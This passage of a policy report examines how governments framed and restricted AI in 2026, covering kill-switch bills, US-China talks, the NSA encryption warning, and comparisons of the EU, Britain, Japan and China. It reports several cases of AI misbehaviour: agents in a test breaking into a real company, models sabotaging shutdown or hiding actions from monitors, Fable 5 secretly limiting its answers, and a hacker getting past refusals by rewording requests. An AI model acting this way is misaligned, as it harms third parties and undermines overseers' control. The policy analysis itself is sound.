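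A Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters on September 30 that the agency was also investigating the AI industry. Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so the September warnings can't have prompted it.

One reported step that autumn did restrict access. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) relays a report that officials wanted to secure American systems before the companies shared their new models with partners. If the report is right, the White House made this request less than two weeks after Amodei had called for more evaluators and more international cooperation. Officials cited the models' hacking ability, not extinction or loss of control.

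### Talks with China

Warnings about dangers to all humanity seem to have had their clearest international result at the summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in late September. The two governments agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their statements, which differ mainly in that the White House wrote "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese government wrote "AI."

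Xi sounded more worried than Trump. AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that Xi said AI should always be under human control, while Trump said he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is." By November Bessent was using language closer to Xi's. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that he expects the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command."

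As of November 17, neither the US nor China had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). There seem to be no public reports from early December confirming that the November talks took place.

Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one government might alert the other when an autonomous agent gets unauthorized access to websites in either country. But he said each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The US federal bills that would require such reports haven't passed.

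Nathan Sears's theory predicts that rivalry between great powers will defeat attempts to protect humanity as a whole. The dialogue is a small exception so far, because the United States and China agreed to it while competing over AI. But it requires very little of them, since neither government has to slow its companies down or open a laboratory to inspectors. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the summit's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship can support.

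### Three bills in Congress

Many members of Congress took the warnings more seriously than Trump did, but by early December Congress had passed none of the main bills. Three of these bills would create ways to restrain a dangerous AI system, but they would give that power to different people.

| Bill | Danger | New power or duty | Who would hold the power | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
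| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | Loss of control, or unintended AI conduct that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million in damage | Emergency orders to limit, slow or shut down a system | Secretary of homeland security | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
| Senator Kennedy's bill | Emergencies in which someone needs to stop an AI system | Developers must install a kill switch | Private actors | The Senate blocked it in September |
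| FRONTIER Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | Catastrophic risk | Audits and incident reports; suspension of development if catastrophe is imminent | Commerce Department, with licensed independent auditors | In the House Energy and Commerce Committee; Trahan is revising it |

Lieu and Moran's bill is the most restrictive of the three. It would cover systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train and earn at least $500 million a year. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, officials could act when, for example, a system sabotages a shutdown instruction or hides its actions from the people monitoring it. Their orders would have to be proportionate, so they might tell a company to disable one ability before telling it to shut down the whole model. A company that defied an emergency order could owe up to $20 million a day. At that rate, a developer that just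 met the revenue threshold would owe a year's revenue from the system after 25 days.

But the bill might not apply to the attack that made it famous. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that a covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing," and that covered systems must be offered to outside customers. OpenAI's agents were in a structured test and used an unreleased model. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its role, so they may have written most of it before they knew the details. Or they may have wanted to let companies provoke bad behavior in tests without risking a shutdown. That would be sensible, but it doesn't help a company attacked during someone else's test.

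The FRONTIER Act has roots in a draft that Obernolte and Trahan published on June 4, which Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes. The draft defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm had to come from a model that helped make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack, or took harmful action without meaningful human oversight. This definition covers both human attackers and machines out of control, which shows that legislators can write one rule for both frames.

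The bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development only if there was an "imminent catastrophic risk." Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that supports the bill, wants the government to have tools it could use earlier, when auditors first find a gap in a company's safeguards. An attack like the one on Hugging Face might show such a gap without coming close to 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

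Fidler and Kristoffersen note that Kennedy's bill would give private actors the power to stop a model. Even a kill switch, then, doesn't have to move decisions to the executive.

Other proposals varied even more. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to permanently ban superintelligent AI, while Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler proposed asking NIST, the standards agency, for guidelines on tracking AI agents. So people who shared much the same alarm asked for very different things, as companies using national-security language had in 2025.

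Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Lieu will become the fourth-ranking House Democrat in January, but he wants his bill to pass before then. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote in December. Instead, Trahan began rewriting the bill, and she may go ahead without him. Her version would override only state laws weaker than it and add audits of AI systems that help build new models.

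A Democratic Congress would still find it hard to pass such a law, because Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI and can veto bills. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. The bipartisan sponsorship of these bills suggests that some Republicans would vote to override, but probably not enough.

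The election wasn't a clear mandate to address catastrophic AI risk either. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote, but some of them may have been thinking about electricity bills.

### The encryption warning

In early December the danger was to encryption, and this time officials tried to calm people down. On December 2 the NSA said that leading AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption systems now in use. It called the discoveries part of a "significant threat" and told operators of sensitive military and intelligence networks to upgrade at once. The same day, it and two other federal cyber offices said in a joint statement that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread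 threat" to encryption. The White House repeated this assessment the next day at its meeting with the accord companies.

These statements are compatible because spies can collect encrypted messages now and decrypt them years later, so upgrading can be urgent even if nobody can break the encryption yet. The upgrade is to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand attacks from both today's computers and future quantum computers. It's a form of resilience because it helps society withstand a dangerous ability instead of trying to limit who has it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other companies publicly supported the upgrade.

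But the details stayed secret. A US official told the *Wall Street Journal* that the warning didn't concern the theoretical findings Anthropic had published that week, but wouldn't say which companies had made the discoveries (the report appears in Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*). In a post quoted in WPXI's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade encryption systems*, Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare, wrote, "Yes, it's a big deal," and added that he couldn't give all the details yet.

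The NSA may have gone further in private. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays a *New York Times* report that the agency had asked both companies weeks earlier to stop this research and confine any future work to a small team that coordinates with the NSA. Neither the agency nor the companies have confirmed this.

If the report is accurate, this request was restrictive on all three measures. It would keep knowledge out of public view, limit who could do the research, and give a security agency a say in the work. The request came before any public warning, and officials played down the danger when they spoke. The Paris School's emphasis on the routines of security professionals explains such a case better than the Copenhagen School's emphasis on speeches.

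There may also have been a good reason for the secrecy. Researchers who find a software flaw often don't publish it until it is fixed, and thieves could use a method for breaking encryption as soon as it became public. Whether the secrecy is reasonable depends largely on how long it lasts.

### Why the response was milder

No binding order seems to have limited access to AI models in response to the warnings of catastrophe. In June, by contrast, officials had restricted two of Anthropic's models within three days of their release. The two limits reported in the autumn, on British testers and cryptography research, both concerned hacking or code-breaking. So in 2026, framing AI as a catastrophic risk came with less restriction than framing it as a cyber weapon.

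Greater danger in June doesn't fully explain the difference. The jailbreak that led to the June directive was a demonstration that harmed nobody, while in July OpenAI's agents broke into a real company. But officials had other reasons to fear Anthropic's models. On June 11, the day before the directive, Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the NSA, said that Mythos had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. In the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026), an unnamed official later said that the model had found vulnerabilities within hours but had not necessarily been able to exploit them that fast. Even this milder account would worry the agencies whose systems had the flaws.

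Timing explains what happened in Congress better than what happened in the White House. When Amodei published his essay, the House had only one week left before a break that lasted until after the elections. But Trump didn't need Congress. His administration had restricted models by letter in June and could have tried that again.

The evidence for lobbying is also weak. The leaders of several AI companies publicly asked for a slowdown, and Representative Sam Liccardo said in September that both large developers and safety advocates supported disclosure and outside audits. Still, a voluntary accord costs companies much less than a law with fines of $20 million a day, so private lobbying may have influenced the choice between them. Meeting records and drafts of the accord would help show whether it did.

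Officials may have thought the earlier controls were enough, since developers were already showing the government some models before release. That would make sense if the problem were dangerous products, but a review just before release can easily come too late to prevent an accident like OpenAI's, in which agents were using an unreleased model in an internal test.

The government's existing powers probably explain more. Export-control law gave officials a quick but legally doubtful way to stop Anthropic from serving foreigners. The law is much less suited to an agent that escapes from its developer's own test, because no foreign customer is involved. Partly for this reason, Lieu and Moran are trying to create a new shutdown power, but new powers usually need a legislature's consent.

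The absence of an enemy probably mattered too. In the autumn, *The New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials considered a former executive at one of Nvidia's major customers to be a Chinese intelligence asset. Members of both parties then pushed to add stricter limits on chip exports to the annual defense bill, according to Lau and colleagues. On November 16, the Commerce Department addressed a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips through data centers in other countries.

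House Speaker Mike Johnson had said in September that Congress couldn't rush AI legislation, but in November he supported adding chip restrictions to the defense bill. He may have found it easier to act against China than against a danger with no human enemy behind it. But the chip restrictions also had two advantages that the AI safety bills lacked, an existing system of export controls to build on and a large bill already moving toward a vote.

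## Do governments that frame AI differently respond differently?

Other governments describe AI differently from the United States. The European Union mainly emphasizes product safety and fundamental rights, Britain emphasizes security, and Japan mostly emphasizes economic growth. China describes AI as both a source of national strength and a danger to political order. If security framing reliably led to restriction, Britain and China would withhold more information, limit access more and centralize more decisions than the EU and Japan do. China partly fits this prediction, but Britain mostly doesn't.

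### The European Union

The basic design of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes from European rules for products such as machinery and toys. A company must check that a high-risk AI system, such as software for screening job applicants, meets legal requirements before selling it. The law doesn't cover AI used only for military, defense or national-security purposes.

Legislators still included a category close to catastrophic risk. A general-purpose model has "systemic risk" if it is among the most capable and could do large-scale harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. The law presumes that a model qualifies if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's 2023 order. Its preamble mentions cyberattacks, loss of human control and help with weapons.

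Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have owed different information to different people:

- The public gets a summary of the content used to train the model.
- Companies that build products on the model get an account of its abilities and limits.
- The AI Office, a part of the European Commission, gets technical documentation on request. If a model has systemic risk, its developer must also notify the Commission and report serious incidents.

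Most developers of open-weight models don't have to provide the second and third kinds of information unless their model has systemic risk. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and protect them from theft.

A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 details these rules. Developers that sign it give the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model with systemic risk. They publish summaries only as far as this helps people assess or reduce the risk, and they may cut anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive business information. Officials must also keep trade secrets confidential. So European regulators can learn much that the public can't, even though the EU didn't adopt these rules as a national-security measure.

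The Commission can also tell a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU. This could affect European customers in much the same way as the June directive on Anthropic's models. But the Commission is a civilian regulator, and its power comes from a published law that states the grounds for using it. A government evidently doesn't need a national-security frame to give itself strong powers over access to models. The frame may matter more for how officials use such powers and whether they have to explain themselves.

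### The renaming of the British institute

Britain offers a rare before-and-after comparison because its government changed the framing from safety to security but kept the same organization. The government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models, and on February 14, 2025, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed it the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced closer work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and a new team on criminal misuse. It also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

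Kyle promised a "renewed focus" but said that the institute's work "won't change." Ten days later, in a statement published as UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), he said the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on." Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift*, however, called the change a significant shift in mission. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute saw the partnership with the defense laboratory as a turn toward military and national-security uses of AI.

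Kyle was mostly right, except about bias. A year before the renaming, AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) already prioritized chemical, biological and cyber misuse and AI systems that act on their own. But it also described a study of bias in career advice. A language model recommended that a teenager who liked French and history become a diplomat 93% of the time when told the teenager's parents were affluent, but only 13% of the time when told they were less affluent. The government said the institute would no longer focus on this kind of work.

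AISI continued other research on society after its name changed, publishing work on whether chatbots misinform voters and why models flatter their users. It has also announced £27 million in funding for research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. In his own statement to Parliament, Kyle warned that risks might come "from the models themselves." So concern about loss of control continued under the security label.

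The institute also seems to publish more since it was renamed. Its blog has 23 posts from the year before the renaming and 72 from the 20 months after, or about two a month before and three and a half a month after. Blog posts are a crude measure, since some only announce partnerships. The institute was also young and hiring quickly, so it would probably have published more even if it had kept its old name.

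In early 2024, when "safety" was still in its name, the institute kept its methods confidential and planned to publish only selected results. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) reports that the institute's first results identified five models only by colors, such as "red" and "purple." The institute named the models in two later reports, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and continued to after the renaming, in reports on Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In 2026 it also disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had taken unauthorized action against real people and organizations.

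The UK AI Security Institute still publishes some results only in summary. It had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025, according to *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025). Its first report on trends across these tests, released in December 2025, aggregated the results, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Beaumont, who directs the institute, also mentions exercises with national-security partners, which outsiders have little chance to examine.

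Britain's experience is better evidence about secrecy than about access. Its institute isn't a regulator and doesn't decide whether companies release their models, so it had no power to restrict access under either name. Its American counterpart, CAISI, has no binding powers either, and both governments treated AI as a security matter, but only CAISI began sharing less with the public.

In an exception to CAISI's silence, AISI published a joint assessment with CAISI of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, in July 2026. The assessment found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading closed American models in hacking ability. American officials may have been more willing to publish unflattering results about a Chinese model than about American ones, but one report isn't enough to establish that, especially since the British institute published it.

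### Japan

Japan's parliament passed a law in May 2025 to promote the development and use of AI. It created no licenses or fines. Companies are supposed to cooperate with government policy, and officials can investigate harmful uses of AI and offer guidance. The law restricts very little, which fits an economic framing of AI.

The law did centralize decisions, though, by setting up an AI strategy headquarters led by the prime minister, with the rest of the cabinet as members. A government can move authority to the executive without framing AI as a danger, since a government that wants growth may also want one office in charge.

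Japan's legislators also described AI as important for national security, and gave this as a reason to keep the ability to develop it at home. In 2023, before passing this law, Japan restricted exports of 23 types of chip-making equipment, after the United States imposed its own controls. So a government can encourage AI at home while restricting exports of the hardware behind it, much as the United States did in 2025.

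### China

Chinese officials have used security language both to promote AI and to control it. Zeng (2021), in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China*, argued that the central government was turning AI into a security matter to mobilize local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public. In this case, securitization justifies exceptional investment in AI. It gives a mayor, for example, a good reason to subsidize a data center.

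Zeng (2025), in *ChatGPT as a security threat*, argues that ChatGPT's success made China anxious about falling behind the United States and about its ideology and the security of its regime. The government responded with rules on generative AI meant to keep the country stable. In securitization theory's terms, the referent object (the thing to be protected) was the political system, whereas American officials in 2026 were mostly worried about computer networks.

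China's rules reflect this. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the public there have had to keep its output within political limits. If a service could influence public opinion, the company must also complete a security assessment and register its algorithm. Rules that took effect in September 2025 require labels on AI-generated content. An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, provides for both support for AI research and closer monitoring of AI's risks.

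But Chinese companies have continued to publish the weights of very capable models. AISI found in 2026 that two of these models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. A Chinese company may have to register a chatbot before offering it to users in China, even though anyone abroad can download and alter the model behind it.

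This is hard to explain if calling AI a security matter generally leads governments to limit who has access to it. It makes more sense if officials restrict whatever threatens the thing they want to protect. A chatbot that criticizes the Communist Party threatens the party's control of public opinion, but a foreign programmer using a Chinese model doesn't. Commercial interest probably matters too, since free models help Chinese companies win users abroad. Zeng himself argues in a book on China's AI policies that economic priorities drive them more than security does.

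His two articles also expose a weakness in the theory. If securitization can explain both a campaign to build AI and rules to control it, an observer can't tell from security language alone which to expect. The observer also needs to know what officials are afraid of losing.

Chinese officials have also paid some attention to warnings about danger to humanity. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements by Chinese leaders, including a July 2026 speech in which Xi called for a "just and equitable system" of global AI governance. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) describe the creation of the China AI Safety and Development Association as pivotal for the country's governance of frontier AI, but expect it to face substantial challenges at home. The rules described above deal mainly with content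 and public services, so concerns about danger to humanity seem to have influenced binding law less than concerns about political stability have.

### Catastrophe in American state laws

Some American state laws use the language of catastrophe without relying on a foreign enemy, so they provide a separate test. These laws include California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The law defines catastrophic risk with the same thresholds as Obernolte and Trahan's federal draft, 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and includes incidents in which a model evades its developer's control. Despite this alarming definition, the law is mostly about disclosure.

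Since January 2026, large developers of frontier models have had to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days, and alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law doesn't require an outside audit, but developers must disclose how much they involved outside evaluators.

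Companies may remove material from what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must keep the full version for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe what kind of information they removed and why. A company whose model was good at attacking power grids could therefore hide the details, but it would be harder to hide that it had left something out. Incident reports are exempt from California's public-records law, though the emergency office must publish an anonymized summary of them each year from 2027.

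New York's legislators originally went further, passing a version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 that would have forbidden a large developer to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes that dropped the ban and brought the law closer to California's. The revised law, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours, and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator.

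In California and New York, warnings of catastrophe led to more public information and no general limit on access. But the states had few other options. A state can't classify a company's test results as national secrets or impose federal export controls. California also has good economic reasons not to drive away the developers based there. The mild response may reflect the limits of state power as much as the framing of AI as a catastrophic risk.

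### An attempt to score policy texts

A better test would check, across hundreds of policies, whether those with more national-security content also contain more restrictions. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), Carvão, Adler and colleagues built a tool that seems suited to this. They selected 91 policies, mostly American, and wrote 31 descriptions of topics a policy might cover, such as export controls or whistleblower protection.

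Their software cuts each policy into overlapping passages of 200 words. It converts the passages and the descriptions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then measures how similar they are. The closest passage determines how well the policy matches a description. The researchers combine these matches into scores out of 100 for five subjects, including national security and safety. They give the following scores to some of the policies discussed in this report:

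| Policy | National security | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Federal export rule on advanced chips | 34.21 | 31.58 |
| Diffusion rule on chips and model weights | 56.56 | 51.31 |
| EU AI Act | 51.58 | 58.08 |
| California's SB 53 | 50.85 | 55.28 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 50.28 | 53.28 |
| Colorado's AI Act | 56.69 | 60.69 |

For national-security reasons, the chip export rule restricts who can buy chips, yet it has by far the lowest national-security score in the table. Colorado's law, which is mainly about discrimination by automated systems, has the highest. The software measures whether a text discusses a subject, but doesn't distinguish between promoting, restricting and exempting it. As the Paris School would expect, an export rule full of technical specifications can restrict a great deal while hardly mentioning danger.

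The scores can't show whether national-security content and restriction go together. The 20 policies that Carvão and colleagues classified under safety average 54.7 on national security, while the 19 they classified under national security average 50.0. Small differences also mean little. SB 53 appears in the data twice, as an example of both safety policy and industrial policy, and its safety score is 55.28 in one place and 43.87 in the other. The scores for the EU law also differ between the paper's table and its text.

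The tool could still help with a better study. Researchers could have people label each provision as a restriction, a disclosure duty, an incentive or an exemption, without knowing how the policy's supporters described AI. They could then compare those labels with the language officials used in speeches and debates. This would measure framing separately from restriction, which the current scores don't do.

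### How the jurisdictions compare

The table compares the jurisdictions on the three measures of restriction. It counts a government's powers over access whether or not officials have used them.

| Jurisdiction | Main frame | Withheld information | Limits on access | Who has authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Product safety and rights, with a category for systemic risk | Partly; regulators see much more than the public | Yes, in law; the Commission can have a model withdrawn | A civilian regulator |
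| United Kingdom | Security | Partly; the institute publishes selected and combined results | No; the institute has no such power | A civilian department with security partners |
| Japan | Economic growth | Little required by the AI law | Not for AI models; yes for exports of chip-making equipment | The prime minister and cabinet |
| China | National strength and political stability | Yes; political limits on what models may tell the public | Yes for public services; little for open weights | The central government |
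| California and New York | Catastrophic risk | Partly; companies may remove sensitive details | No general limit | Civilian state offices |

The EU uses less national-security language than any government here except Japan, yet it has one of the strongest formal powers over access. Britain uses security language freely but has almost no such powers. At least in this small set of cases, a government's framing (second column) is a poor guide to how much that government can restrict AI.

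Where the developers are based may explain more. Lutnick's letter led Anthropic to shut off two models worldwide because Anthropic is an American company that needs the American government's permission to export. Officials in Brussels or Tokyo could at most keep those models out of their own markets. Britain has important AI researchers, including much of Google DeepMind, but an American company owns DeepMind. Governments without their own frontier developers have less to restrict, and they may hesitate to drive foreign ones away.

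Legal tradition affects how governments respond, too. The EU already had a system for checking products before sale, so it extended that system to AI. China already controlled what people could publish online, and Japan has often preferred guidance to penalties. The United States already had export controls from earlier technologies. Each government mostly used the tools it had, and officials may then have chosen a frame that suited those tools.

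Alliances also make these cases less independent of one another. Japan's chip controls followed American ones. Britain renamed its institute three days after Vance played down AI safety in Paris, so the new name may have been chosen partly to please Washington. The institute also relies on American companies for access to most of the leading models. If the White House did ask OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold models from British testers, as Reuters relayed, American policy could reduce what the British public learns even if Britain's framing of AI stays the same.

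Comparing a single jurisdiction before and after a change avoids some of these problems, because the legal system and local industry stay much the same. Britain's institute kept publishing after Britain adopted the security label. In New York, negotiators kept the catastrophic-risk framing in the RAISE Act but dropped the ban on releasing dangerous models.

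## When is restriction justified, and what limits its costs?

Even if security framing pushes governments toward restriction, some restrictions may be worth having. The best arguments for limiting access to an AI technology are about how much harm it could do and how hard it would be to defend against, however officials describe it.

### The vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (harmful in part). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided one through luck rather than care, and that a technology can't be uninvented.

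In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Nick Bostrom asks readers to imagine that anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. In that scenario, Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, would want to keep the method secret. But he couldn't persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why, which would spread the idea. A government that banned nuclear research couldn't explain the ban in public either. Here the danger creates the need for secrecy, whereas critics of securitization usually trace secrecy to the habits of intelligence agencies.

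The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls its "semi-anarchic default condition." That condition has three features:

- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from carrying out illegal acts.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems.
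- People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population or the loss of more than half of global GDP for over a decade. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would cause mass destruction whatever the punishment, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion.

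Bostrom thinks only extremely effective policing and strong global governance would protect against most black balls. In his policing scenario, everyone wears a device that films them constantly. This would cost $140 per person per year, or less than 1% of world GDP. He acknowledges that surveillance could protect despots and that a world government would be a single point of failure. He doesn't say whether the benefits would outweigh these drawbacks, and he considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true.

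His argument therefore gives only limited support to any particular restriction on AI. He calls censorship a stopgap at best, because other people will rediscover the dangerous idea. But he thinks a short delay can help, especially if protective technologies arrive before the destructive ones.

### Keeping dangerous models in few hands

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes an AI policy based on this kind of worry. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement, and Schmidt chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Their paper accordingly frames AI as both a catastrophic risk and a national security issue.

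*Superintelligence Strategy* says governments should let a technology spread widely if it mostly helps defenders, and restrict it if it could cause a catastrophe and mostly helps attackers. It puts engineered pathogens and attacks on power and water systems in the second group. Its nonproliferation policy aims to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists and other rogue actors. Governments would track advanced chips much as they track enriched uranium, companies would guard model weights, and models would have safeguards against misuse. The paper also calls for an international ban on publishing the weights of any model as capable as an expert virologist.

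However, they don't want to hide everything from rival states. They say Chinese nationals make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies, and that removing them all would drive talent abroad and weaken the United States. They also reject a secret Manhattan Project for superintelligence, because China would probably notice it and might attack it. By this reasoning, the June directive went too far in barring Anthropic's foreign employees from the company's newest models.

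### Making society harder to hurt

By contrast, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that governments should reject nonproliferation. They expect AI to spread through society gradually, as electricity and the internet did.

They first object that governments couldn't enforce restrictions. Many organizations already know how to build capable models, and training gets cheaper every year, so controls would have to become harsher to keep working. They also think restrictions would make society more fragile. If most software relied on a few approved models, a flaw in one of them would affect everything built on it, much as worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. If someone stole or leaked a model, a government that had relied on keeping it secret would have few other defenses. Restrictions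 would also concentrate power in a few companies, and only their researchers would have enough access to study the models' safety properly.

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. Some of their proposals, such as protecting the free press and whistleblowers, hiring technical experts into government and building early-warning systems, should help whatever AI turns out to be like. They also recommend promoting competition and open models, but cautiously, because they concede that these policies could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

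They want most defenses to be outside the model. A model that writes a persuasive email usually can't tell whether the user is a marketer or a fraudster, but an email filter can check for signs of a scam. Uren describes a case that supports this. A hacker with limited skill used two commercial models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to help break into at least 14 companies. He told the models that he was doing authorized security testing, and they flagged a total of ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions. Each time, he reworded the request and continued.

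The case is good evidence against relying on safeguards, but it could also support stricter limits on access. If a model can't tell attackers from defenders, a company may want to vet customers before giving them the model, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing. Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis, so they don't fully answer officials who mainly fear a foreign army.

### Where the two sides disagree about facts

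Both sides think a technology's availability should depend partly on whether it helps attackers or defenders more. Much of their disagreement is about the facts, which differ between hacking and biology.

Kapoor and Narayanan disagree with *Superintelligence Strategy* about how long restrictions can keep a capability scarce. In their 2026 follow-up for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they say that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. The British testing institute estimates a similar gap of four to seven months for hacking ability. But the gap is short partly because Chinese companies choose to publish their models' weights. The Chinese government could stop them, and the ban that *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes would depend on it doing so. Training would still get cheaper, though,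 so a ban would probably only lengthen the gap.

Experts also disagree about whether defenders can keep up. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang emphasize "patch lag," the time between finding a software flaw and repairing it. In power and water systems, it can last for years or decades because operators can't shut the equipment down or because the company that wrote the software no longer exists. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automated tools have for years found flaws at a scale no human could match, and that defenders made good use of these tools even though they were free to everyone. Each side seems right about its own examples. A tool that finds flaws can help protect a browser that updates itself every few weeks, but it may only make an old water plant easier to attack.

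The most important disagreement is about how much harm one person could do. An engineered pathogen could spread from a single release, and *Superintelligence Strategy* reports that some models already outperform experts on many virology tests. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that an attacker would also need materials and equipment, which society can control, and hands-on skill. A written test doesn't show whether a model could teach someone that skill.

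How much one attacker can do also affects whether partial restrictions are useful. Suppose devastating civilization might take anywhere from one attacker to a million, and each tenfold step in that range is equally likely to contain the number needed. Halving the number of attackers would then reduce the risk by only about 5 percentage points. Bostrom uses similar reasoning about reducing the number of people who want to cause mass destruction, and it applies equally to a rule that keeps half of them from using a model. If harm instead rises in proportion to the number of attackers, as it roughly might with ordinary cybercrime, the same rule would prevent half of it. Access limits that some attackers can evade may therefore be most useful against crimes that don't pose an existential risk.

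### What the 2026 controls cost

Matthew Ferren, who used to work on cyber strategy at the Defense Department, criticized the June directive while it was still in force (*The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*, Council on Foreign Relations, 2026). The White House had been trying to use a temporary American lead to fix software before adversaries got similar models. He estimated that the best Chinese models were three to eight months behind, so each week without access used up part of that lead. He thought defenders should have the tools even if some attackers also got them.

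The directive probably did modest direct damage to security. It lasted 18 days, and some defenders may have kept using the older Mythos Preview, since public accounts of the directive mention only Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Nobody seems to have measured how many flaws went unrepaired because of it.

The damage to trust could last longer. Ferren cites a report that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told other G7 leaders that the ban showed the danger of relying on American models. An ally that builds a hospital system on such a model now has to consider that Washington could suddenly switch it off. The government isn't solely responsible for this damage. Ferren notes that Anthropic had apologized shortly before the directive because Fable 5 had been secretly limiting its answers to users suspected of trying to copy it.

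Uren raises a more basic objection, calling the attempt to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". He thinks governments should prepare for a time when anyone can run a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. Kimi 2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, came out about two months after Opus 4.5. An independent evaluation found it competitive on structured cybersecurity tasks, though worse at finding and exploiting flaws.

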